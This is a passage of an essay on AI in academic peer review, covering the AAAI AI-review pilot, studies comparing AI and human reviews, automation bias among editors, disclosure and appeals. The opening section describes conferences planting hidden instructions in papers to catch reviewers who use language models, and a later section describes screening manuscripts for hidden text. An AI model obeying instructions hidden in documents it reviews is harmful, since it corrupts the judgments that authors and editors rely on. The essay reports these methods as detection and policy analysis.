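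Some researchers object to the method itself. NeurIPS later used hidden instructions too, and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist who was reviewing for the conference, calling them "a trap that presumes bad faith". Auer initially rejected one paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions, and changed his mind only when he found them in a second paper. The NeurIPS committee said it was telling reviewers who noticed the instructions not to penalise the papers. In response to the wider criticism, Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, said that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI text without making any effort.

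A researcher in Lausanne told Nature (*Major conference catches illicit AI use*) that the rejections would only demotivate reviewers, who would avoid the no-AI option in future. Others thought more conferences should issue such rejections.

The method also missed most violations. Kim and colleagues report that, in an anonymous survey after the review process, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy admitted using a language model. The hidden phrases turned up in only about 1.5% of the reviews. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey counted any use and excluded people whom the organisers had already caught. Still, the gap is large, and Agarwal and colleagues concede that they may have caught only some of the most careless cases. A reviewer who rewrote the model's text could easily escape detection. The organisers accepted many missed violations in exchange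 for almost no false accusations, which seems right when the penalty is so severe.

Ye objects that detecting a model's involvement does not reveal which judgements the reviewer delegated or whether the reviewer could defend them. A reviewer who pasted in a model's summary but formed every criticism alone would have faced the same penalty as one who never opened the paper. The organisers reply that both had broken a rule they had explicitly accepted, which is a good answer to a penalised reviewer.

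This answer is weaker for the reviewer's co-authors, who also lost their paper. They could have known about the risk, because ICML had warned that it might reject a reviewer's submissions. But they could do little to prevent the rejection beyond reminding their colleague of the rules, and the control condition applies to authors as much as to editors. The organisers could give a co-author a precise and checkable reason for the rejection, but that reason would concern a review she had not written.

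## AI-written reviews and the editor's own judgment

ICML punished reviewers who secretly used a language model to write their reviews. AAAI openly commissioned an AI review of every paper that went to full review at its 2026 conference. Area chairs therefore knew which review was AI-written, but not necessarily how much it had influenced their own opinion of the paper.

### The AAAI pilot

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 model checked each paper for weaknesses in five stages: story (the problem and the main claim), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with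 a donation. A second model checked for problems such as biased comments or clues to an author's identity, and people inspected whatever it flagged.

The AI reviews did not replace any human reviewers. Every paper also had at least two human reviews in the first phase, after which area chairs and senior committee members decided which papers should continue. Only authors whose papers reached the second phase could respond to their reviews. A paper might therefore have been rejected in the first phase partly because of an AI criticism that its author had no chance to correct, although the same was true of human criticisms.

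The organisers asked authors and committee members to rate individual reviews and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored better than human ones on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising matters the respondent had not considered (0.61 points). But respondents found them more likely to overemphasise minor issues, to contain technical errors of their own and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions. The most common complaint in written comments was that AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

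The survey was voluntary, and authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Only 12 of the responses about AI reviews came from area chairs, who do an editor's work, so the survey provides very little evidence about their views.

Among committee members of all ranks, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. Most of them might have formed their own opinions, or they might have barely read the AI review. People are also bad at recognizing what has influenced them. A reviewer who first learned of a weakness from the AI review could sincerely remember finding it herself.

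Biswas and colleagues measured more directly how often the system missed errors. They used a language model to insert 783 errors into papers accepted at the previous year's conference, one error per test paper, and another model to judge whether each review caught the error. They compared the full system with a single prompt asking for a review.

| Type of planted error | Number planted | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
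|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

An area chair who relied on the AI to check correctness would have missed about a quarter of the correctness errors. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of significance errors, but only 45% appeared in the finished reviews, so the system left out some problems it had found. Someone who reads only the finished review can't detect these omissions.

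The test measured missed errors but not false criticisms. The team also checked for invented references, a known problem with language models. Among 1,356 references in 100 reviews, they found only one mistake, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue.

### AI reviews against paid experts

The human reviewers at a huge conference are often rushed and sometimes inexperienced, so outperforming them is not a very demanding test for AI. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with stronger human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to read a colleague's draft and suggest improvements before the author submits it to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

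The sample comprised 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no other tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search. King and Worthington then used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare each AI review with its human counterpart, choosing a different company's model so that the judge would not be grading the output of a related model.

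Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes how a judge ranked two reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources, and rated each from 0 to 10. It made every comparison twice, with the reviews in opposite order, and a review won only if the judge preferred it both times.

*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) compares AI and human reviews in pairs and reports that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area. Three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs without knowing that a machine had written half of the reviews, and they preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews also contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones and cited no fabricated sources.

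An AI judge might favor AI-written reviews for their style. King and Worthington tested this by having the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and the AI reviews kept their advantage. The advantage also held when they compared only reviews of similar length, and when the judge could read the manuscript. The editors' verdicts make it even less likely that a preference for AI style explains the result, though they cover only ten manuscripts.

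Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays several criticisms of the study. Nearly all the manuscripts were quantitative, a language model generated the criteria for comparing reviews, and the former editors may not have been specialists in the manuscripts' subjects. The last criticism matters most here because a review can impress an outsider and still miss the flaw that would lead specialists to reject the paper. Erz nonetheless considers language models excellent at reviewing and uses them on his own drafts.

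The greater difficulty for an editor is that rapidPeer's reviewers had instructions to help the author revise and not to focus on whether the manuscript suited a particular journal. An author may welcome 20 suggestions, but an editor needs to know whether any of them is a reason to reject the paper. The respondents at AAAI found AI reviews weak at this kind of judgment. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

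They cite two other comparisons from 2026, one favouring human reviewers and the other favouring AI. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, a medical journal, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing the source of each review. These results can both be true because the first concerns the reviews' content and the second concerns editors' opinions of them. A well-organised review could earn a high rating while raising fewer distinct points.

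*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR and *Nature Communications*. The AI criticisms did not consistently match human reviewers' substantive concerns, but they did raise additional points. This favours adding an AI review to the human ones over replacing them, since replacing them would deprive the editor of anything only the humans noticed.

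Turner describes a more radical arrangement, one of King and Worthington's policy options, in which the journal publishes an official prompt. Authors run it on their drafts, revise, and submit the final AI review with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. The editor reads both alongside a second AI review, generated from a prompt the journal keeps private. The editor calls in human reviewers for hard cases and makes the decision.

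Authors would benefit from answering the criticism before anyone has judged the paper. But the editor would have to rely largely on two AI reviews to decide which cases are hard. If both reviews overlooked the same flaw, the case would look easy and no specialist would see the paper. Turner welcomes AI help in improving papers but thinks an accountable person must decide whether a paper is important enough to publish, because this is a judgement about what a field should read.

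### An AI review before the human ones

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI tool adapted to the journal's standards review each manuscript on arrival, before any human reviewer does. The article appeared in August in *Management Science*, where submissions rose by 22% in 2025. After the AI review, the author writes a short response or withdraws the paper. Every paper that proceeds goes to human reviewers, who receive the original manuscript, the AI review and the author's response. A deciding editor then weighs their reports. The AI may not recommend acceptance or rejection.

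Authors can contest the AI review early, when a correction is most useful. Suppose the review contains a false claim that a study of hospital waiting times ignored staffing levels, when the author had included them in an appendix. The reviewers receive the claim and her response together, before they have relied on the claim in their reports. She cannot revise the manuscript at this stage, so all the reviewers judge the version that the AI reviewed.

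Under this arrangement, an author discouraged by a harsh but mistaken AI review could withdraw before any person had read her paper, and the journal would have no rejection to explain. Authors would also spend time answering generic criticisms. Bhargava and colleagues suggest tracking how long authors take to respond and changing the prompt if the issues raised in the AI reviews do not predict editorial outcomes.

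#### What the model assumes

To find out when the proposal would help, they built a mathematical model in which every manuscript has a true quality and each reviewer estimates it with some random error. They measure inaccuracy by variance, the average squared error. Reviewers become more accurate as they spend more time on a paper, but each extra hour helps less than the one before. The editor averages their estimates, so independent errors partly cancel out.

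Once all the reviewers have read the same AI review, its error affects every report and no longer cancels out. Let *w* be the weight that reviewers give the AI review, *A* the variance of the AI's error, and *B* the variance of the average of the reviewers' own errors. The variance of the editor's estimate is then

*w*²*A* + (1 − *w*)²*B*.

Adding reviewers reduces *B* but leaves *w*²*A* unchanged. The best weight is *B*/(*A* + *B*), so reviewers should rely on the AI more when it is more accurate relative to their own judgement. Reviewers who rely on it too little waste information, while those who rely on it too much spread its mistakes through all the reports.

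In their first numerical example, the editor's estimate has a variance of 0.476 with three human reviewers and no AI. The journal then drops one reviewer and divides that person's time between the other two, which makes *B* 0.598. It also shows them an AI review with an *A* of 2. If they give the AI review a weight of 0.2, the variance of the editor's estimate becomes 0.04 × 2 + 0.64 × 0.598, or about 0.463. The estimate is slightly more accurate than before, even though the AI is less accurate than any of the three original reviewers.

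In this example, this gain comes from the AI's additional information, although Bhargava and colleagues attribute part of it to the extra time that each remaining reviewer has. By their own formula, two reviewers with extra time and no AI do worse than three without extra time (a variance of 0.598 against 0.476). If the journal kept all three and also gave them the AI review, the variance would fall to about 0.385, so dropping a reviewer loses most of the improvement. A journal that wanted better decisions would have more reason to add the AI review than to remove a person. Dropping a reviewer makes more sense if the journal cannot find a third one.

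The gain also depends on how much the reviewers rely on the AI. In the same example, the new arrangement improves on the old one only if reviewers give the AI review between about 15% and 31% of the weight. At 50%, the variance rises to about 0.65, considerably worse than with no AI. A journal cannot set this weight by issuing an instruction, and it is a fixed input to the model.

Several other assumptions favour the proposal. In the model, neither the AI nor the reviewers are biased in a particular direction, and their errors are unrelated until the reviewers see the AI review. If the AI tended to undervalue unconventional work, it could shift all the reviewers against the same paper, and the variance would not reveal this. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for experiments on papers that appear novel. Their model also leaves out the editor's time, withdrawals and the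 author's response, so it provides no evidence that the response, the main safeguard for authors, corrects many errors.

#### Reviewers who already use AI

Bhargava and colleagues defend the proposal partly by questioning whether independent reviewers still exist. They call the tools that reviewers consult privately "shadow AI." *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites an AI detector's finding that about 21% of reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference were fully AI-generated, and reports that more than 30% of referee reports at the journal *Organization Science* show some AI use. Two reviewers who privately consult the same chatbot may make the same mistake, and the editor will take their agreement as confirmation.

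Journals' rules on AI use do not remove the need for an editor's own judgment. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, the *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft reports with AI if they check the facts and remain accountable, whereas Elsevier bars reviewers from uploading any part of a manuscript to AI tools. An editor at an Elsevier journal may still receive reports that break this rule.

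An official AI review at least lets the editor see one source that reviewers may share. If it criticizes staffing levels and two reviewers repeat the criticism, she can check whether they add reasons of their own. If they don't, she has one criticism repeated across three documents. But reviewers may also keep using their private tools, and Bhargava and colleagues concede that a journal cannot entirely prevent this.

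### How closely editors look

An editor could correct for all this by reading the paper herself. Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026), in *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, found that only some do. They interviewed 27 area chairs who had served at ICLR and showed them sketches of four possible AI tools. Fourteen drew on their own seniority to reach decisions, and tended to read papers and argue for promising ones. Others saw themselves as judges who should listen to the reviewers, and were reluctant to read the papers or offer opinions. The chairs spent anywhere from about ten minutes to several hours on each paper.

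The same AI review would therefore affect each of their decisions differently. An area chair who has studied a paper for three hours can notice that the AI has misread an equation. One who spends ten minutes comparing reviews can check the AI's claims only against other reviews, some of whose writers may also have seen the AI review. She has full authority to overrule any of the reviews but very little basis for doing so. Five of the area chairs were already worried about whether it was appropriate to overrule human reviewers.

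Eighteen said that when reviewers disagreed, they relied on long, detailed reviews that gave concrete evidence and whose writers took part in the discussion. This habit made sense when such reviews took effort to write. With a language model, adding detail takes almost no effort, and respondents at AAAI complained that the AI reviews were too long. An area chair who still treats thoroughness as a sign of care may give an AI review more weight than it deserves.

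The interviews took place in August and September 2023, when language models were much weaker, so the area chairs' opinions of AI may have changed. The pressures they described have probably not eased, since some were already handling more than 20 papers for one conference. Twelve thought an automatic summary of the reviews useful, but many feared it would make area chairs lazy. One imagined a tool that misclassified a reviewer's sentence and led to a wrong decision, and asked, "Who will be responsible for such a mistake?"

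### Evidence from outside publishing

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. Bhargava and colleagues and Arous and colleagues both draw on experiments from outside publishing, which can show that editors might have this bias but not how often they do.

Bhargava and colleagues describe experiments by Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in which people often adopted wrong AI recommendations even on tasks they could do perfectly without help. They did so partly out of laziness and faith in the machine, but also because they felt uncomfortable disagreeing with an algorithm that an institution had endorsed. An AI review that arrives under the journal's name has this kind of endorsement, perhaps more than a chatbot the editor opens herself. But participants conformed less when they thought their decisions had serious consequences, which may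 offer editors some protection.

Research in medicine, law and other high-stakes fields is mixed on whether AI improves people's decisions. Arous and colleagues cite studies in which people made better decisions with AI under time pressure, and others in which the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone. People sometimes trusted wrong recommendations and sometimes ignored useful ones. An editor could make either mistake, so a warning to "be sceptical of the AI" might replace one with the other.

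In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of public policy and technology, surveyed 41 policies that assign people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies make flawed algorithms seem legitimate. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both before the agency adopts the algorithm.

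Green's argument does not depend on the size of the harm, so it applies to journals even though a rejected manuscript is a smaller harm than a wrongful detention or a lost welfare payment, and authors can submit elsewhere. COPE recommends that an editor take part in every final decision, on the assumption that this will protect authors. On Green's view, a journal should have to show that it does, for example by checking whether its editors catch mistakes in AI reviews before relying on them to do so.

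### When the machine is usually right

Suppose an editor working alone would make the right decision on 80% of papers, an AI review would point to the right decision on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on 260 out of 1,000 papers, with the AI right on 180 of these and the editor on 80. The editor would decide 900 papers correctly if she always followed the AI, compared with 800 if she always relied on her own judgment, but her approval would then add nothing to the AI's review.

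The editor can do better than the AI only by working out who is right when they disagree. She would have to settle more than 180 of the 260 disagreements correctly, or about 69%. If the AI were right 98% of the time, they would disagree on 212 papers, and the AI would be right on 196 of them. The editor would then have to settle more than 92% correctly to avoid making the decisions worse. As AI reviews improve, an editor who disagrees with one is more likely to be wrong.

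Bhargava and colleagues' formula supports the same conclusion. If the AI's variance in their first example fell from 2 to 0.1, the best weight for reviewers to give the AI's opinion would rise from about 23% to 86%. If both reviewers used that weight, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.75. The editor would have a more accurate estimate, but her two human reports would be close to copies of the AI's opinion.

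This makes it a bad idea to judge editors by how often they overrule the AI. A journal that expected its editors to overrule one AI criticism in ten would push them to reject sound criticisms in order to look independent. Frequent agreement also doesn't prove that an editor is careless. If she tests the AI's objection to a statistical method and finds it correct, she has made the criticism her own in the sense that Ye requires of reviewers, even though she changes nothing. Her approval is meaningless if she would have approved whatever the AI had written.

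Disagreement is therefore a better reason to look again than to overrule. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an AI agent and human checkers agreed on 86%. A third check settled the rest and found errors on both sides. An editor could similarly recheck the disputed table or equation herself, or ask a specialist about it. Checking only disagreements would still miss any error that she and the AI shared. In the first example, that was 20 papers out of 1,000, and it would be more if the AI had influenced her opinion.

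The percentages also make sense only if every decision has a right answer, and only some parts of a review do. A researcher interviewed in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* says AI is best at finding checkable inconsistencies, such as a number in a table that does not match the text, and weaker at judging novelty and significance, where its opinions can border on flattery. Whether a journal should publish a solid replication or a riskier new idea depends on what the journal is for. An editor can defer to a reliable machine about an equation, but she should still give the author her own reasons for preferring one kind of paper to another.

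### Keeping an opinion of one's own

Arous and colleagues suggest hiding AI-generated material until an area chair has formed an initial judgement. An editor might read the manuscript and write down its main strength and its most serious problem before opening the AI review. She would then know whether her judgement differed from the review, and she could not mistake its criticism for her own.

They base the suggestion partly on an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. Judging first made them more independent of the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad, so an editor who judged first would also need to recheck any point on which they and the AI disagreed. Judging first also requires time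 to read the paper, which an area chair who spends ten minutes on each of 20 papers does not have. A journal could require it only for borderline papers, but someone would then have to identify those papers without the AI.

Withholding scores is easier. AAAI's reviews had none, and Bhargava and colleagues would ban recommendations too. An editor then cannot sort manuscripts by score and reject the bottom third, so she has to read the reasons, though she may still just count them. Several of the area chairs whom Arous and colleagues interviewed worried that a neat list of arguments would reduce their decision to tallying pros and cons, and an AI review with two strengths and eleven weaknesses suggests a verdict even without a score. Withholding scores also discards possibly useful information. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* cites a Stanford system whose scores agree with a human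 reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers agree with each other. An editor could reasonably look at such a score after reaching her own decision, to see whether she should reconsider.

A journal can also keep the AI review from some of the human reviewers. Bhargava and colleagues point out that withholding it from one reviewer makes the reports less alike, but that the reviewer loses whatever time it would have saved. If that reviewer independently raises the same objection as the AI, the editor has much better evidence for the objection than if three people raise it after reading the AI review. If the journal chose at random who sees the AI review, it could also estimate how strongly the review influences those who read it. The arrangement fails if a reviewer who isn't shown the AI review consults a private chatbot instead.

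Some area chairs wanted software that would make them edit an AI summary before using it, and would let reviewers confirm that it represented their views fairly. The reviewers' confirmation is the more promising safeguard, because a tired editor can change a few words without thinking, but a reviewer is likely to notice when a summary presents her minor reservation as a fatal flaw.

None of these measures shows whether an editor would notice a bad AI review, but planting known errors could. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a trial at a general medical journal in which 221 reviewers read a manuscript with eight planted weaknesses. They found two on average, and 16% found none. These results can't be compared directly with AAAI's 64%, because the manuscripts and errors were different, but they show that human review that looks careful can miss most of a paper's flaws.

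A journal could test its editors by planting a mistake in an AI review. For example, it might insert a confident but false claim that the study had no control group, then see whether the editor checked the methods section or repeated the claim in her draft decision letter. The review should also include sound criticisms, because otherwise an editor with poor judgment could pass the test by rejecting everything the AI wrote.

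The journal should run such tests on old manuscripts whose authors have agreed, because a planted criticism that nobody caught could get a live submission wrongly rejected. Editors who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so the results would overstate how well they normally catch false claims. If they still missed most of the false claims, the journal could not honestly present their approval as a check on the AI. It would have to give them fewer manuscripts or limit the AI review to points they could verify in the time they have.

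## What authors are told and how they can appeal

An author can't see whether an editor checked an AI review or merely copied it. She usually gets a decision letter, perhaps some reviewers' reports, and whatever the journal has posted online about its procedures. The journal might also owe her notice that a machine took part, reasons for the decision, and a review of the decision by someone who can change it. It can supply any one of these without the others. For example, a publisher that announces on its website that it screens manuscripts with AI has given notice but no reasons, and an editor who explains a rejection in detail may never mention the model that found the problem.

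An author can hardly appeal on the grounds that software made a mistake if she doesn't know that it assessed her manuscript or what it flagged.

### Notice that a machine took part

In its 2021 discussion document, COPE gives authors "the right to be informed" about which processes a journal has automated and where it used AI decisions. It also asks publishers to present any AI-powered automation clearly to the authors, reviewers and editors concerned. "Right" is a strong word for a document that isn't formal policy. COPE may expect more of journals now, since it introduced Core Principles and a new version of its Code of Conduct in summer 2026, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026).

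ICMJE is more exact about the content of the notice, which should name the tool and its purpose. But its section on AI doesn't specify whom the journal should tell, so a publisher that informed only its editors could argue that it had complied. In *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, ICMJE asks journals to publish a clear description of how they review each type of manuscript, as a service to authors. That description would be a natural place to list the tools.

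Neither organisation settles whether a general announcement is enough. Suppose a journal states on its website that "AI tools may assist our editors in assessing submissions". Authors still wouldn't know whether a tool affected their own manuscripts. A line in the decision letter would be more useful, for example "Software suggested two of your three reviewers, and the editor approved them." But if every letter listed every program used, including trivial ones such as a figure counter, authors would soon stop reading the list.

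*A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing* (Alves, Kučinskas and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what authors want to be told about a journal's use of AI. The journal *Astronomy & Astrophysics* wrote to 28,787 recent authors and co-authors in May 2025 and received 2,944 responses, about 10%. Respondents rated possible measures on a five-point scale. They gave most importance to telling authors when the journal uses AI in editorial work or peer review, and to having explicit policies on when and how it does so. They rated disclosure for particular tasks, such as choosing referees, editing language or formatting, slightly lower, and disclosure of purely administrative uses lowest.

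This order of priority is sensible, though it is surprising that respondents did not put AI in referee selection at the top. Their main worry about peer review was whether reviewers are expert and fair, which depends heavily on who chooses them. Many liked the idea of AI suggesting reviewers as long as editors kept oversight, so they may have pictured a list of names rather than a system that sends and cancels invitations by itself. Alves and colleagues warn that the people who chose to respond may differ from those who didn't. The survey closed in June 2025, before vendors launched several of the scoring and summarising tools now on sale.

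It is hard to establish how often journals tell authors that they use AI. In *Artificial intelligence in scientific publishing*, an editorial in a Spanish sociology journal, Gordo and Casanovas Romeu (2026) write that most editors use AI, without telling authors, to screen manuscripts, spot fraud or find reviewers. They attribute this claim to Zhou and Soulière's article on COPE's 2025 forum, but a forum discussion is weak evidence of what most editors do. Babker's literature review supports the more modest claim that authors often can't find out which tools processed their manuscripts or whether an outside company kept a copy.

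### Reasons for the decision

When a journal automates a step, COPE wants authors to learn how the algorithm arrived at its result. Most authors are told less than that, but even an explanation of how a tool works does not explain why a manuscript should be rejected. Daniel, the invented hydrologist whose groundwater study scored 2 out of 10 for methods, could learn that the tool compares methods sections with those of published articles and still not know what was wrong with his.

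ICMJE lists the proper grounds for a decision as a manuscript's relevance to the journal, originality, quality and contribution to evidence about important questions. It does not require editors to tell authors which of these decided the matter. An editor may reject a manuscript at any time before publication, without sending it to reviewers, and for reasons unrelated to its quality. ICMJE also wants editors to reject unsuitable manuscripts as soon as possible so that authors can submit elsewhere, which is a fair argument for short letters. In *Editor Roles and Responsibilities*, the Council of Science Editors comes closer to requiring reasons by asking editors to communicate decisions "in a clear and constructive manner".

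Human editors often reject manuscripts without giving authors a useful explanation. In a 2025 study for the journal *Learned Publishing*, Nguyen and Vuong analysed 304 rejection letters, of which 266 were desk rejections. According to Boos's summary, 40.6% of the desk rejections offered only a generic statement that the manuscript did not meet the journal's criteria, and another 18.8% cited only a "strict evaluation process". Together, these account for about 158 letters that gave authors nothing they could use. In more than 97% of all the letters, editors attributed the rejection to the authors' shortcomings, and in under 3% they acknowledged any limitation on the journal's side. Boos's summary doesn't identify the journals, so it is unclear how typical the letters were.

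The comparison is awkward for anyone who objects to machine scores because they explain nothing. An author who learns that her methods scored 2 out of 10 at least knows which part of the manuscript to worry about, which is more than those 158 letters offered. The score still gives her very little to answer, as two invented letters to Daniel show. Suppose his study concludes that a new pumping station lowered the local water table. The first letter reads:

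> Dear Daniel,
>
> Our assessment software rated your manuscript's methods 2 out of 10, below the level we require for peer review. An editor has considered this assessment, and we cannot take your manuscript further.

The second rejects the same manuscript:

> Dear Daniel,
>
> You conclude that the pumping station lowered the water table because levels in your six wells fell after it opened in April 2021. Your equipment table shows that you replaced the sensors in four of those wells in the same month. You do not report checking the new sensors against the old ones, so I cannot tell whether the water fell or the readings changed. I am therefore rejecting the manuscript.
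>
> Ruth, handling editor

Daniel can act on the second letter. If he compared the old and new sensors in a supplementary file, he can point to it. If not, he can show that levels also fell in the two wells where he kept the old sensors. Or he may realise that Ruth is right, recalibrate his data and send a better manuscript to another journal. Any hydrologist who hears an appeal could check his answer against the manuscript.

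With the first letter, he can contest only the procedure. He can ask whether the editor read the manuscript, whether anyone had tested the software on hydrology papers, and who decided that a score of 2 was too low. These are good questions, but the publisher and the vendor have the answers. He can't dispute the software's finding because he doesn't know what it was. He might guess that the problem was the small number of wells and write two pages defending it, when an unusual statistical test had lowered the score.

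The first letter has the advantage of giving notice of AI use. Daniel can't tell from the second whether Ruth raised the objection about the sensors herself or a language model did. This hardly matters if the objection is correct, but it matters a good deal if Daniel never replaced any sensors, because the journal may have sent other authors invented objections from the same model. Ruth could cover both cases by adding one sentence: "An AI tool pointed out the change of sensors, and I confirmed it in your table."

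Even a specific reason for rejection may not be the real one. Ruth could have rejected the manuscript because of its score and then asked a language model for a plausible objection to put in the letter. Daniel can test this to some extent by answering the objection fully. If he proves that the sensors agreed and Ruth still refuses without giving another reason, he can fairly suspect that she didn't reject the manuscript because of the sensors.

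### Asking someone to reconsider

COPE allows an author with a valid reason to challenge a decision that AI made or influenced, through the same process as a human decision. The author should present sound arguments that the process was flawed, or that the journal treated her unfairly or discriminated against her. She can send these to the journal's editors or the publisher's management. Being able to go to management is important because a handling editor may be unable to reopen a manuscript that the system has closed, or to change the setting that closed it. ICMJE asks journals to state their appeals process clearly and to have a system for responding to appeals and complaints, but leaves the details to them.

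Using one appeals process for every decision is practical because nobody has to settle in advance whether the editor or the machine made it, which can be impossible when an editor read a score before she read the manuscript. But journals designed their appeals for disagreements between people, and some of their rules work badly when software made the judgement. Medical Journals Sweden's *Peer Review Appeals* warns authors that its editors "rarely reverse the original decisions" and that rejection often involves an editor's view of a manuscript's priority, importance or relevance, which authors usually can't address through an appeal. That is reasonable when the editor formed the view herself. But if she took it from a program that rated the manuscript's significance, the same rule would mean that authors usually couldn't challenge the program's rating. A journal could avoid this by exempting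 from appeal only those judgements that an editor made herself and can explain.

Who hears the appeal also matters. At one Cambridge University Press journal, authors write to the Executive Co-Editors, and an editor then reviews the appeal and makes the final decision. With several co-editors, the appeal could go to an editor who hasn't handled the manuscript. She would be a better check if she read the manuscript and the author's argument before seeing the machine's score, because otherwise she would start from the same number as her colleague.

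In *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, Li (2026) examined 15 public policy documents from ten organisations, including COPE, Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and several computer science conferences, and found no appeal or complaint route specific to AI. He was looking for a route for authors who believe that disclosing their own use of AI counted against them, and did not look for appeals against software run by the journal. He notes that several of the organisations have general appeals procedures. He also excluded the instructions of individual journals, which may go further.

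The grievance Li had in mind is real. Nine of the ten organisations require authors to disclose AI use, and the tenth, a conference on AI and ethics, bans AI-written text. Only Wiley states that using AI to develop a manuscript "is not grounds for rejection", and it does so in its author guidelines, which reviewers may never see. Li cites an experiment in which readers rated writing lower when they knew that AI had helped with it. An author who expects that reaction has a reason to withhold the honest disclosure the journal asked for.

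AI reviewers can react to disclosures too. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports no evidence that they penalise authors for disclosing AI assistance. Some did penalise a statement that an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all penalised a statement that AI had done all the work.

An editor could investigate this kind of complaint more easily when the reviewer is a model than when it is a person. She could delete the disclosure, run the review again several times and see whether the verdict improves, whereas a human reviewer can't forget what he has read. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* recommends that conferences and journals that require disclosure test whether changing the statement changes acceptance decisions under their own procedure. A journal could offer the same test to an individual author who appeals. This would fit within COPE's single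 process, and Li proposes extending existing appeals procedures to disputes about AI disclosure.

Gordo and Casanovas Romeu write that authors rarely go beyond an immediate rebuttal of a rejection, which they call a "practical resignation" that makes opacity seem normal. Babker adds that authors who receive AI-generated demands often have nobody to ask what the demands mean. A proposal in *Management Science* would let authors answer an AI review before human reviewers rely on it, when correcting a mistake takes less effort than an appeal.

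### Agreeing in advance to a rejection by AI

Boos's untested system instead lets authors decide, when they submit, whether AI alone may reject their manuscript. The system removes the author's name and any hidden text before the three language models score the manuscript from 1 to 5 on each of their four criteria. The author's choice partly determines what happens next.

| Result, in the order the system checks for it | Default: "always human review" | Opt-in: "AI-authorized rejection" |
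|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions or signs of tampering | An editor inspects the manuscript | An editor inspects the manuscript |
| Two of the three models score the same criterion below 3.5 | No separate rule | The models reject the manuscript and no person sees it |
| The overall average is at least 3.5 and no criterion averages below 2 | Three human reviewers read it | Three human reviewers read it |
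| Anything else | The author gets it back for revision | The author gets it back for revision |

An author who opts in therefore accepts a stricter standard as well as a different judge. The opt-in setting can reject a manuscript for two middling clarity scores despite a high average, while the default would send the same manuscript to human reviewers. Authors may think they are choosing a more private way to receive bad news, without realising that opting in makes rejection more likely.

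Boos requires two models to agree so that one model "having an off day" can't reject a manuscript. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of wrongly scoring a sound manuscript below 3.5 on any one criterion, and mistakes on different criteria are unrelated. If the models err independently, at least two of the three will be wrong about the same criterion 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Over four criteria, the system would reject about 10.7% of sound manuscripts (1 − 0.972⁴). If the three models always erred together, it would reject about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), the same as a single model would.

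The 10% is invented, so the real figure could fall anywhere in that range or outside it. Boos concedes that models of this type often learn from overlapping data and may share blind spots, such as undervaluing new methods. Boos also cites a study of similar models by Shen and colleagues, in which the best of five open models placed only 35% of 200 transplantation manuscripts in the correct quartile of journal quality, where random guessing would average 25%. Boos treats this as a reason to keep human judgement mandatory, but the opt-in setting removes it.

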